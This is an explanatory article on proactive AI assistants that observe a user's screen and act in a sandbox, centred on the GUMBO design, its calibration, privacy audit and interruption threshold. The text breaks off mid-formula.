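# AI assistants that carry out their own suggestions in a sandbox

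## From watching a screen to acting on it

A proactive assistant is an AI that starts helping without an explicit request. Some of these assistants watch what a person does on a computer, infer what might help, decide whether the idea deserves the person's attention, do some of the work and then show the result. They do this work in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact outside it. The sandbox is meant to let the assistant make progress before the person has agreed to anything.

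*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest published design, GUMBO, a desktop app built at Stanford University and Microsoft Research. GUMBO uses a "general user model" (GUM), a growing collection of statements about one user that software infers from that user's activity. Omar Shaikh, the first author, ran GUMBO while writing the paper. When a friend's wedding invitation appeared on Shaikh's screen, GUMBO, unprompted, found a place to rent a suit within Shaikh's budget.

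### Five steps from an invitation to a list of shops

The confidence scores below are the ones Shaikh and colleagues use to illustrate the design.

1. Observe. GUMBO captures the screen as the user types and clicks, and a model that can process images turns the captures into text. An observation is raw material of this kind, such as a screenshot or a notification. Here it is the invitation.
2. Propose. From its observations the assistant infers propositions, which are sentences about the user, each stored with a confidence score between 0 and 1. That the user is invited to a friend's wedding scores 1.0, because the invitation is there to read. That the user needs to buy or rent a suit scores only 0.4, because nobody has written it down anywhere. GUMBO then looks up related propositions (the user owns no suitable formal wear, 0.6; the user needs to budget as a doctoral student, 0.5) and generates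 five suggestions, meaning concrete pieces of help it could offer or carry out. One of them is to search for cheap suit rentals in Chicago, where the wedding is.
3. Decide. GUMBO can generate far more relevant suggestions than anyone would want to read. It therefore estimates whether surfacing a suggestion, which means showing it to the user, has a higher expected utility than staying silent. (Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up.)
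4. Execute. GUMBO could leave the user with the advice to find a rental shop. Instead it runs the search. It does not order a suit: an order is a side effect, a change outside the assistant's own working memory, and the design excludes side effects that nobody can reverse.
5. Report. The shops appear on a page of suggestions, each of which GUMBO has already taken as far as it can. The user can open a chat about the result or rate it with a thumb up or down, and the rating goes back into the user model as one more observation.

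The order of the last three steps is unusual. A human assistant would probably ask "shall I look for a suit?" and wait for an answer. GUMBO searches first, and the user finds out when the results are ready. This saves a round of questions, but the search is based on a guess the user has had no chance to correct. The user might be planning to borrow a suit, or to decline the invitation.

### Chatbots, task agents and automation rules

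With a chatbot, the user would have to notice the problem, open a conversation and type in the city, the date and the budget. Without that context, the chatbot has little information to use. In an example from Shaikh and colleagues, a writer types "help me with this section" and the chatbot asks which section.

An agent does more of the work, but the user still has to ask for it. OpenAI's documentation for ChatGPT recommends Chat mode for questions, brainstorming and quick edits, and Work mode for a task with several steps that ends in a result the user can review. A user who asked Work for affordable suit rentals in Chicago might well get the same list that GUMBO produces without being asked.

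Fixed automation rules do start by themselves. OpenAI's help pages describe tasks that run whenever a new Gmail or Slack channel message arrives, or when there is activity on a GitHub pull request. But the user has to write both the trigger and the response in advance. The rule "When a wedding invitation arrives, search for suits" would work for somebody who foresaw the need, but it would also run for a user who already owns three suits, because it has no model of the user.

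An assistant that watches the screen is not necessarily proactive. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the documentation for a research preview of that name, describes software that turned screenshots on a Mac into written memories for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Codex drew on those memories when the user prompted it, so the user still began every exchange. OpenAI announced a replacement, Computer History, on 13 August 2026, according to iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT for Mac can now remember everything you do on your computer*. OpenAI says Computer History is off by default and covers only the apps and websites the user selects. It takes no screenshots. 9to5Mac reports that ChatGPT may use it to suggest automating a repeated workflow, which is at least a small amount of help the user didn't request.

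### Lumière, interface agents and the missing numbers

The ambition is much older than language models. Researchers at Microsoft began the Lumière project in 1993, and *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), a paper first presented in 1998, describes their prototype. It followed a person's mouse and keyboard actions in Excel and estimated what the person needed and whether they would welcome help. It used a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities, in which each new piece of evidence changes the estimates for the rest. A pause after a burst of activity raised the probability that the user wanted help, although the network also allowed for an unrelated distraction. In one demonstration, a user searched through several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and stopped. This raised the probability above a threshold, and the prototype opened a small window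 offering help. If the user ignored such a window, it closed after a brief apology.

The team also studied whether people could do this job. Human experts sat in a separate room, watched a copy of the user's screen and typed advice, while the users believed that an experimental help system was tracking them. The experts could identify goals from the screen alone, but they found it hard and were typically uncertain. Users took even poor advice seriously and began trying the features it mentioned, and the experts then read this activity as a sign that they had guessed right. A modern assistant could make the same mistake if it counts a click on a list of suit shops as proof that it guessed right.

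In January 1997, Microsoft shipped a descendant of the prototype, the animated Office Assistant that most people remember as Clippy the paperclip. It covered thousands of possible user goals, though with shallower models than the prototype's. Microsoft left out the mechanism that offered help based on probability or expected utility, and users saw the Lumière-style inferences only when they asked for assistance. Clippy's reputation for interrupting people is therefore not evidence against decision-theoretic help.

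Also in the 1990s, Pattie Maes at the MIT Media Lab developed interface agents, programs meant to learn a user's preferences, anticipate needs and automate tasks. Shaikh and colleagues discuss one of them, Firefly, which recommended films. In their view, the problem was that each new agent needed its own specialised dataset and hand-crafted learning objective.

Lumière had a similar problem with numbers. A rule for deciding when to interrupt needs the probability that the user wants help, the value of that help, and the costs of wrongly speaking up or staying silent. Experts estimated the probabilities by hand for about 40 problems in Excel, and the researchers needed a specially modified version of the program to get at the user's actions. The team experimented with a cost-benefit analysis, but the prototype relied on a "volume control" that let users set the threshold themselves. It was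 impractical to repeat this work for wedding suits, house moves and everything else that appears on a screen. Shaikh and colleagues call the need for a model of costs and benefits "a major cold start hurdle" for systems of this type.

Large multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, made this easier. Such a model can describe a screenshot from almost any application, so no one has to modify the application. When prompted, it can also give numerical estimates of how likely a user is to find a suit search valuable, how much the search would help, and how disruptive an unwanted interruption would be. GUMBO gets its estimates this way, with no further training. Its decision rule comes from earlier work by Eric Horvitz, who was first author on the Lumière paper and co-wrote the GUMBO paper.

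The models supply estimates, but not necessarily good ones. When prompted, a language model will give a number for how disruptive any interruption would be, and the rule will use that number whether or not it is accurate. The published trial of GUMBO was also small, with five people using it for five days. GUMBO ran on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 VL, open models far weaker than those of late 2026, so the trial's scores are more dated than the design.

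### Products in late 2026

In September 2025, OpenAI tried a milder form of unrequested help with Pulse, which sent updates to ChatGPT users. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Fidji Simo, who said the aim was progress "even when you don't think — or know how — to ask".

Assistants that also carry out tasks reached a mass audience a year later. Meta launched Muse in August 2026, and by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). That report doesn't cover what Muse observes. OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September as a rival to Muse (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). Only Pro subscribers could use Dots at first; Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that the feature needed a great deal of computing power. On 2 December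 the company extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* presents them as assistants that work across the user's apps. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) adds that they can complete tasks on the user's computer, which is different from watching its screen. Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet on 21 October, by waitlist, for US subscribers to its Pro and Max plans. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an assistant that monitors connected apps, sends a short brief each morning and otherwise messages the user only when something needs attention. Google Labs opened CC as an experiment in December 2025. At launch, CC used Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive to produce a daily briefing by email.

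Connected accounts are a more common source of observations in these products than GUMBO's stream of screenshots, and the choice affects what information an assistant can get. If the wedding invitation arrives by email, an assistant with access to the mailbox can find it. If the friend sends it through a messaging app that the user never connected, only software that watches the screen will pick it up. Only such software would also capture the evening the user spent browsing formal wear and closing the tabs after seeing the prices.

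### Attention and permission

Suppose the assistant finds one shop with a suit in the right size for the wedding weekend. Whether this is worth the user's attention is a separate question from whether the assistant may act on it, though a yes to one is easily mistaken for a yes to both. The assistant may check the weather in Chicago freely, but the forecast is hardly worth an interruption a month before the wedding. Reserving the last suit in the right size could be very useful, but it would spend money the user had not agreed to spend.

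In one of OpenAI's examples for Dots, the assistant notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The $300 difference is a good reason to tell the user, but the assistant still needs the user's approval to request the refund.

GUMBO's expected-utility comparison considers only whether a suggestion is worth the user's attention. Its inputs are the probability that the user would value the suggestion, the benefit of completing it, and the harm done by interrupting needlessly or by staying silent when the suggestion would have helped. None of these inputs reflects what the user has allowed. The design handles permission separately, by requiring that execution cause no irreversible side effects and by keeping external tools such as web search off until the user turns them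 on.

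## How screenshots become candidate suggestions

Every suggestion GUMBO makes starts from propositions in its user model. If the model wrongly records that the user owns no suit, a search for rental shops is useless, however well timed. In Shaikh and colleagues' design, software turns screen activity into text, writes propositions from the text (Propose), looks up older propositions on the same subject (Retrieve) and merges new evidence with old (Revise). A privacy filter runs just before Propose.

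### From the screen to text

A small program called an Observer captures the screen. Qwen 2.5 VL 72B transcribes what is visible and describes what the user did across up to ten frames. Each observation includes its source, a timestamp and an identifier, so anyone can trace a proposition back to its evidence.

The description of the activity matters as much as the transcript. In one sample from the GUM paper, Omar Shaikh is using Figma, a design tool, to lay out a mock-up of GUMBO's interface, which includes cards reading "Suit Rentals in Chicago" and "Flights to Chicago". Someone planning the trip might see the same words, so only the description shows that he is designing an interface and not shopping. Llama 3.3 70B, which writes the propositions, can't read images, so it couldn't recover this detail if the first model left it out.

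Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, measured how good such descriptions are. They recorded three ten-minute sessions, wrote 354 descriptions by hand and had a judge model score how similar machine-written descriptions were to these, from 0 to 1. Captioning a whole session at once scored 0.48. Splitting it into shorter chunks raised this to 0.57, and the best version, which also used keystrokes and mouse movements, reached 0.70. Keystrokes helped most with brief events that screenshots alone tend to miss, such as a single typed command.

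Motives are harder to infer than actions. *GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on recordings of novices working in programs such as Photoshop and Excel. The best model picked the user's immediate goal from four options 71.4% of the time. It identified the user's state (exploring, frustrated, debugging and six others) only 44.6% of the time, and the models often mistook frustration for purposeful work. These models are more than a year old and newer ones probably do better, but some of the ambiguity is in the recordings. A user who closes a page of formal wear may have found it too expensive or remembered that they already own a suit.

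### Propose: a sentence and two scores

In Propose, Llama first explains how the observation relates to the user, then writes the proposition. For the wedding, the explanation might be that a friend sent an invitation and the user opened it. Llama then adds a confidence score from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. The 1.0 for the invitation and the 0.4 for needing a suit are rescaled scores.

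Shaikh and colleagues ask the model to state its confidence in words because the probabilities it assigns internally to its own output are often too high. They also tell it to be cautious, since the user may have looked at an application on the screen for only a second. They ask it to score how much evidence supports the proposition, which differs slightly from how likely the proposition is to be true, but their evaluation treats the score as a probability.

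The second score is for decay, or how quickly a proposition goes out of date. For example, the proposition that the user is eating ice cream decays much faster than the proposition that the user is a doctoral student, which will hold for years.

### Retrieve: relevance, recency and diversity

Suppose Propose has just written that the user is likely going to a friend's wedding in Chicago (0.8). Retrieve now searches the stored propositions for related ones. It begins with BM25, a standard formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It then reduces each relevance score *r* according to the proposition's age:

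$$\tilde{r}_i = r_i \cdot \exp(-2\,\alpha_i\,t_i)$$

Here *α* is the decay score and *t* is the age in days. If *α* is 0.1, a proposition keeps 82% of its relevance after one day, 25% after a week and 0.2% after 30 days. If *α* is 0.6, it keeps 30% after one day and almost nothing after a week.

The paper is inconsistent about what a high decay score means. One passage gives "Author is a Ph.D. student" a score of 1.0 because it decays slowly, but in the formula a higher score makes a proposition fade faster. Even if the formula is followed, a wedding invitation seems to fade too quickly, since it often arrives months ahead. If 0.1 is the lowest possible score, the invitation will have lost nearly all its relevance by the time the user needs a suit, unless something on the screen brings it up again.

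Retrieve also tries to avoid returning the same fact several times. It picks propositions one by one, and at each step it chooses the one with the highest value of

$$0.5\,\tilde{r}_i - 0.5\,\delta_i$$

where *δ* is the similarity between the candidate and the closest proposition already on the list. Suppose the list contains "the user has an invitation to a friend's wedding". A near-duplicate with relevance 0.8 and similarity 0.9 would score −0.05. "The user owns no suitable formal wear", with relevance 0.5 and similarity 0.1, would score 0.2 and win, which is the better outcome for an assistant looking for ways to help.

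BM25 can miss relevant information because it matches words rather than meanings. "The user needs to budget as a doctoral student" shares no informative word with "wedding in Chicago", even though the budget makes renting more sensible than buying. Shaikh and colleagues note that one could replace BM25 with neural embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.

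### Revise, and then five suggestions

Llama next labels each retrieved proposition as identical to the new one, similar or unrelated. Where the two overlap, the model receives both propositions, with their evidence and scores, in the Revise prompt and writes a replacement. The 0.4 confidence that the user needs to buy or rent a suit should fall if the user tells the friend "I'll borrow my brother's suit" and rise if the user opens three tailors' websites. A proposition whose confidence drops to zero stays in the store, where the user can inspect it, but ordinary searches skip it.

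These updates don't follow a formula. In the paper's example, the old proposition is that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing, and the new one is that the user messaged some to a colleague during a meeting. Each has a confidence of 6 out of 10, but the merged version, that the user is "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", gets 10. Two pieces of evidence should count for more than one, but a jump from 6 to 10 is large.

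GUMBO then generates five suggestions for each new proposition. The prompt contains the related propositions and the observations behind them, and the model estimates how likely the user is to find any value in each suggestion. Searching for cheap suit rentals makes sense only if the user is going to the wedding (0.8) and owns no suitable clothes (0.6). If those two were independent, both would hold with a probability of 0.48. The model makes a new estimate for the suggestion as a whole instead of multiplying these probabilities, so the result is a guess based on earlier guesses. GUMBO discards suggestions whose wording largely repeats earlier ones, and the rest are candidates for the user's attention.

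### The email study

Shaikh and colleagues first tested the propositions on email, which is easier to control than a live screen. Eighteen people, most of them from the researchers' own institution, each exported their last 200 emails from Gmail's primary inbox. The software processed the emails in order. Each participant then judged whether 30 propositions were accurate, ten from the full system and ten from each of two ablations (versions with parts removed). Participants also ranked the three versions. The win rate below is the share of these comparisons that a version won.

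| Version | Accurate | Brier score (lower is better) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.15% | 0.17 | 0.618 |
| Without Retrieve | 73.28% | 0.36 | 0.463 |
| Without Retrieve or Revise | 74.41% | no confidence scores | 0.420 |

The three accuracy figures are statistically indistinguishable, so a language model reading one email at a time is about as accurate as the full pipeline. Adding Retrieve and Revise together produces propositions that people prefer and confidence scores that better reflect whether a proposition is true. Revise helped little without Retrieve, probably because related emails tend to be far apart in an inbox and the version without Retrieve saw only a sliding window of recent propositions.

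Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is a weak test, because obvious statements are easy to get right. One proposition that counted as accurate was that the participant "is aware of the risks associated with investing", which most people would say of themselves. One participant praised the propositions by recommending them as a substitute for zodiac signs, but people often agree with horoscopes too.

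The five-day trial of GUMBO used screenshots instead of emails. Its five participants judged 79% of the sampled propositions accurate, and the Brier score was 0.28.

Other research finds a similar gap between reading facts and guessing them. *PriMobiBench* (2026) tested how well models could profile users from their phone screens. Depending on the model, they got 59% to 83% of the explicit personal details right, but only 26% to 59% of the attributes that required inference. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), users rated 48.8% of a system's inferences about them completely accurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. They rated another 16.7% "somewhat accurate", which was not an option in the email study's yes-or-no question.

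Accurate information about a user is also not enough to reliably predict what they will do next. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues trained a model on a month of phone use from each of 20 people and had it predict their next eight actions. Its predictions matched what people did reasonably well 17.1% of the time, or 26% when the model was most confident. They point out that even a correct prediction may not be helpful, since someone who habitually procrastinates may not want an assistant that helps them procrastinate.

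### Are the confidence scores well calibrated?

Shaikh and colleagues describe the propositions as "calibrated and accurate". Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the propositions are true. For example, 40% of the propositions with a score of 0.4 should be true.

Their evidence is largely the Brier score. For one proposition, this is the squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. If the user does need a suit, a confidence of 0.4 scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If not, it scores 0.4² = 0.16. The overall score is the average over *n* propositions:

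$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives two baselines for judging a Brier score such as 0.17. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25, whatever the truth. Always answering with the share of cases that turned out true, *ȳ*, scores *ȳ* − *ȳ*². This second baseline is 0.18 for the email study, where accuracy was 76.15%, and 0.17 for the trial of GUMBO, where it was 79%.

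On the email data, GUM's score of 0.17 is clearly better than answering 0.5 but hardly better than repeating a single number, and that gap is smaller than the reported margin of ±0.03. The version without Retrieve scored 0.36, worse than answering 0.5. In the trial of GUMBO, GUM scored 0.28, worse than both comparisons. Answering 0.5 scores 0.25, which is within the ±0.04 margin, so GUM may have done no worse than that, but it did clearly worse than repeating a single number.

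The comparison unfairly favours the constant, because nobody could have known the accuracy rate before the participants gave their judgements. The constant would also be useless to an assistant, since it would give the invitation and the guess about the suit the same 0.76. GUM's confidence scores do separate propositions to some extent, as participants judged every email proposition with the top score to be accurate. A score close to the constant's doesn't prove that a system is useless, since Hoessly shows that even perfect probabilities score about the same when the true probabilities are all close to the average.

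Shaikh and colleagues reply that the errors come almost entirely from underconfidence, meaning that propositions were true more often than their confidence scores implied. GUM's Brier score of 0.28 is consistent with this. When a fraction *ȳ* of the propositions is true, a system that always answers *c* gets a Brier score of *ȳ* − *ȳ*² + (*c* − *ȳ*)². With 79% true, always answering 0.45 would also give 0.28. GUM's answers varied, but the example shows that confidence scores 0.34 below the true rate are enough to produce such a result, even if the system is never overconfident.

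Underconfidence is arguably the safer kind of miscalibration, since an overconfident assistant will act on false beliefs, and Shaikh and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But if propositions scored at 0.4 are true 70% of the time, the assistant will undervalue the suit search and may never mention it. GUM also produced a handful of confident propositions that were wrong, and it occasionally invented applications that the user did not have.

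The sampling makes all of these figures harder to interpret. In the email study, the researchers chose each person's ten propositions to cover a range of times and confidence levels. This is a good way to examine calibration, but the sample may not resemble the full store of propositions. If GUM writes mostly high-confidence propositions, the store's true accuracy could be well above 76%, and its Brier score would differ too. The samples were also small, with 180 propositions from the full system in the email study and only five people in the trial. The rise in Brier score from 0.17 to 0.28 doesn't by itself prove that GUM's confidence scores were worse on screenshots, because a Brier score depends on how predictable the cases are as well as on the quality of the predictions. Hoessly warns against comparing Brier scores across datasets for this reason.

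A better test is to group propositions by confidence and count how many in each group are true. Shaikh and colleagues plot this for the email study, and the curve lies above the line of perfect calibration, as their explanation predicts. The evidence supports using the scores to rank propositions, but not reading 0.4 as a 40% chance.

### The privacy audit

Screenshots capture much that people would not choose to store in a database, so an Audit step checks whether each observation belongs in the user model before it reaches Propose. The check follows contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting, not that it stays secret. For example, a patient can tell a doctor about an illness without violating those norms, but the doctor would violate them by telling the patient's employer.

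The audit retrieves what GUM already contains about the user's habits, then has the language model determine whether the user is disclosing anything new, what type of data it is, whom it is about, who would receive it, and whether it should go to the model. In the paper's example, a professor types a banking password. GUM has stored that the professor discusses money only with a spouse, so the answer to the last question is no and the audit blocks the observation.

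Having the audit work through explicit questions is probably wise. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), which adapts GUM's architecture to show people what an AI could infer from their chat histories, cites evidence that language models fail to apply contextual integrity unaided and do better with this kind of structure. But by the time the audit blocks the password, the vision model has already transcribed it. The audit also relies on the user model it is meant to protect, which contains little in the first days.

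In the email study, participants flagged 7 of the full system's 180 propositions, or about 4%, as privacy violations. Three of the seven came from one participant, who traced the problem to a phishing email. Another participant flagged two and was surprised that GUM had named specific friends. In the trial of GUMBO, the audit let through sensitive topics because a participant had discussed them with other people. The participant thought that GUM's standards should be stricter than a user's behaviour implies, and that users should be able to review the audit itself.

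General User Models' *Core API Reference* lists auditing as off by default, so anyone who installs the released software has to turn it on to get this protection.

### The friend who sent the invitation

The friend, unlike the user, has not agreed to the use of GUMBO, and the invitation may contain the friend's name, the partner's name, an address and a phone number. One of the audit's questions is whom the data is about, but the answers draw on the user's habits and expectations. The participants also flagged the seven violations themselves, and nobody asked the people who had written the emails.

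*PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a privacy filter for assistants that can see a shared screen, acknowledges that the user's choices are not informed consent from the people in the user's chats and notifications. Recall, Microsoft's tool for storing and searching screenshots, raises the same problem. According to *That groan you hear is users’ reaction to Recall*, a person who never turns Recall on has no control over the setting on anyone else's machine, so whatever that person sends can end up in the recipients' databases.

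The friend's technical options are poor. Signal, the encrypted messaging app, blocks screenshots of its own window by default on Windows 11. As jlund (2025) explains in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, the setting covers only the computer it runs on. The friend can't switch it on for the guests, and it would not stop GUMBO, which runs on a Mac.

Filtering out personal details before storage would help. *PerceptFence*'s filter caught about 92% of the secrets and personal details that software could still read in a set of test screens, but it also removed some identifiers that a support engineer would need. A suit search has the same problem. It works just as well without names, but removing the city and the date leaves little to search for.

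The usual reply to such worries is that the data can stay on the user's computer. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) says that Recall is opt-in, stores its snapshots locally and does not share them with Microsoft or third parties. Shaikh and colleagues likewise recommend that people run GUMs on their own computers or personal infrastructure, and they chose open models to make this possible.

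In both studies, the models ran on servers that the research team controlled rather than on users' own devices. The servers used Nvidia H100 chips, which few people have at home. The setup guide from General User Models recommends renting such a chip in the cloud as one option. The software also accepts an OpenAI key, in which case the observations go to OpenAI. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues say that an individual user would find it very challenging to take the same precautions they did, such as using secure servers approved for personal data. They expect cheaper models to make on-device processing practical.

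Local processing would be an improvement because it removes the company that might otherwise hold millions of such records. It wouldn't protect the records from other software on the same machine, though. jlund notes that a local model with the right permissions could scan a person's files to build a profile for advertisers. The friend would also still have had no say in whether an AI read the invitation and kept notes on it.

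## When a suggestion is worth showing

One wedding invitation can lead to dozens of sensible suggestions about suits, flights, hotels and gifts. To choose among them, Shaikh and colleagues adapted a rule that Eric Horvitz developed for an email tool in 1999.

### Horvitz's four outcomes

The tool, LookOut, added automatic scheduling to Microsoft Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to make an appointment or look at the calendar. Its initial training set had about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. When the probability was high enough, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, showed how to calculate what counts as high enough. (In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can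 take the next step.)

The user either has the goal *G* or does not, and the software either takes the action *A* or does not. That makes four outcomes, each with its own utility:

| | User has the goal | User does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Software acts | *u(A, G)* | *u(A, ¬G)* |
| Software does nothing | *u(¬A, G)* | *u(¬A, ¬G)* |

If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are

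$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\text{do nothing}) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

On a graph with *p* along the bottom, each of these is a straight line. They cross at a threshold *p\**, and the software should act only when *p* is above it. Setting the two equations equal gives

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G)]}$$

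The top line is the harm done by acting when the user doesn't have the goal, and the second bracket below it is the gain from acting when the user does.

The threshold for showing a suggestion depends on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold. A larger screen lowers it, since the window is less likely to cover the user's work. Time pressure also lowers it, because a rushed user loses more by going without help. These effects can conflict. For example, someone finishing a paper an hour before the deadline is both rushed and concentrating.

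### GUMBO's threshold

GUMBO needs three numbers for each suggestion: the benefit *B* of completing it, the false-positive cost *C_FP* and the false-negative cost *C_FN*. Staying silent when the user wants nothing counts as zero. Showing the suggestion is worthwhile when

$$pB-(1-p)C_{FP} > -p\,C_{FN}$$

Moving everything that contains *p* to the left gives

$$p\,(B+C_{FP}+C_{FN}) > C_{FP}$$

and therefore

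$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{B+C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

Suppose the suit search has a benefit of 8, a false-positive cost of 4 and a false-negative cost of 6, and the probability that the user would value it is 0.4. On a day when the user has a paper due, an unwanted interruption is much worse, so *C_FP* rises to 10.

| | Ordinary day | Deadline day |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive cost | 4 | 10 |
| Threshold | 4/18 = 0.22 | 10/24 = 0.42 |
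| Expected utility of showing | 0.8 | −2.8 |
| Expected utility of silence | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Decision | Show | Stay silent |

On the deadline day both options have a negative expected utility, and silence is slightly less bad.

The thresholds are easier to judge as ratios of unwanted to valued suggestions. At 0.22, GUMBO allows up to 3.5 unwanted suggestions for each one the user values. At 0.42, it allows only 1.4. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves that two tables of costs that give the same threshold always lead to the same decisions.

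### Scores from 1 to 10

Llama scores the benefit and both costs from 1 to 10. In the prompt, the false-negative cost is how critical the assistance is "if genuinely needed".

Because each score runs from 1 to 10, the threshold can only fall between 1/(10 + 1 + 10), or about 0.05, and 10/(1 + 10 + 1), or about 0.83. If GUMBO is 90% sure that the user would value a list of suit shops, the rule will therefore favour showing it however high the disruption score is, even during a job interview. When all three scores are equal, the threshold is one third, whether Llama gave three 1s or three 10s.

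Part of the problem is that the scale starts at 1. That score means "not disruptive", but the formula still counts it as one unit of disruption. Subtracting one from every score would fix this and let the threshold take any value from 0 to 1. It would hardly affect the suit search, whose thresholds would become 0.20 and 0.43.

Units are a more serious problem. For the sum to make sense, a point of disruption must be as bad as a point of benefit is good, and nothing in the prompt ensures this. "Highly disruptive" and "highly beneficial" both score 10, but an interruption that wrecks an hour's concentration may matter much more or much less than having something to wear at a friend's wedding. Multiplying every cost by the same constant changes no decisions, as Elkan points out, but multiplying only one of them can. If a point of disruption is worth half a point of benefit, the deadline-day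 threshold falls from 0.42 to 0.26, and GUMBO should show the suit search after all.

Small errors in the scores can also change whether a suggestion appears. If Llama had given the deadline-day interruption a 9 instead of a 10, the threshold would have been 0.39 and the suggestion would have appeared. Shaikh and colleagues compared the propositions' confidence scores with participants' judgements, but they report no such comparison for benefits and costs, so we don't know whether Llama's 4 for disruption is close to the score the user would give.

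So these scores are not strictly utilities, but they may still rank suggestions sensibly, since a model would probably rate a wedding in two days as more urgent than one in two months. Because only the threshold affects the decision, the user could supply it directly. LookOut let people set either the utilities or the thresholds, and Horvitz notes that choosing a threshold implicitly chooses a set of utilities. GUMBO's thumbs up and down could serve a similar purpose, but they affect the threshold only if Llama interprets them correctly.

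### Wanting, accepting and needing

The meaning of *p* is also unsettled. Shaikh and colleagues describe it in one place as the probability that the user would find any value in the suggestion, and in another as the probability that the user would select it. Either could apply to a user who doesn't need the help, but *C_FN* is a cost that applies to users who do. For example, a user who has already borrowed a suit might open a list of rental shops out of curiosity and find it mildly interesting. The formula would then include the full cost of leaving a guest without a suit.

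Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use two probabilities instead. One is the probability that the user needs help, and the other is the probability that the user would accept it if the assistant offered. Their assistant speaks when

$$p_{\text{accept}} \geq \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+p_{\text{need}}\,C_{FN}}$$

With costs of 4 and 6, a user who certainly needs a suit should see the suggestion if the chance of acceptance is at least 0.4. If the probability of need is only 0.4, the chance of acceptance has to reach 0.63. A user with a 50% chance of accepting would therefore see the suggestion in the first case but not the second, which seems right. However, the derivation multiplies the two probabilities as if they were independent, when people who need a suit are surely more likely to accept help finding one.

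### Does the rule count the lost benefit twice?

Fu and colleagues' formula has no *B*. They give correct decisions a cost of zero, so the value of helping appears only once, as the cost of failing to help. GUMBO's formula contains both *B* and *C_FN*, so it may count that value twice.

If the benefit of 8 is the difference between having the list of shops and not having it, a user who needs the list loses exactly 8 points when GUMBO shows nothing. Adding a false-negative cost of 6 then raises that loss to 14 without justification. Without the added cost, the threshold would be 4/12, or 0.33, on the ordinary day and 10/18, or 0.56, on the deadline day. The decisions at *p* = 0.4 would stay the same, but GUMBO would no longer show a suggestion with a probability of 0.3 on the ordinary day or 0.5 on the deadline day.

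The figure of 14 is correct if a cheap rental would leave the user 8 points better off than today and turning up without a suit would leave them 6 points worse off, because the two outcomes are then 14 points apart. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome this way, as a gain or loss relative to the situation before the decision.

Elkan's example is a widely used dataset about bank loans. Its cost table includes a charge of 1 for refusing a good customer, which is the profit the bank would have made. Elkan objects that refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether the customer is good or bad, so both refusals should have the same cost. The decision is the same whether the bank records the lost profit as a cost of refusing or as a gain from lending, but if it records both, it will lend too freely.

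Whether GUMBO makes this mistake depends on how Llama interprets the questions, and their wording encourages some overlap. GUMBO prompts Llama to consider urgency when scoring the benefit and "potential setbacks without help" when scoring the false-negative cost. A suit search is urgent because of what happens if nobody does it, so the same setback can raise both scores. Any overlap makes GUMBO interrupt more, because *C_FN* appears only in the threshold's denominator, so raising it lowers the threshold.

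### Several good suggestions at once

Even with the rule in place, Shaikh and colleagues found that suggestions would occasionally "pour through the decision boundary". They traced this to an assumption in Horvitz's framework, which evaluates each action as if it were the only one. An assistant that considers suits, flights, hotels and gifts separately may judge each of them worth an interruption, even though the fourth interruption annoys the user more than the first.

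Their remedy was a token bucket, a standard method of limiting network traffic. Tokens arrive at a fixed rate, each suggestion uses one, and when none are left, no more suggestions get through. They set the limit at one suggestion per minute, which stops a flood but still allows 480 suggestions in an eight-hour day, far more than anybody would read.

A limit on the number of suggestions also doesn't account for what they contain. After the user has seen a list of rental shops, a list of second-hand suits is worth much less, while cheap flights to Chicago are worth as much as before. A rate limiter by itself doesn't pick the best suggestion either. If a mediocre one uses the token, a better one that arrives twenty seconds later can't be shown.

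Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field, propose a budget for interruptions over time. The assistant can enforce it by charging a price for each interruption, high enough to keep the total within the budget. If that price is *η*, GUMBO's threshold becomes

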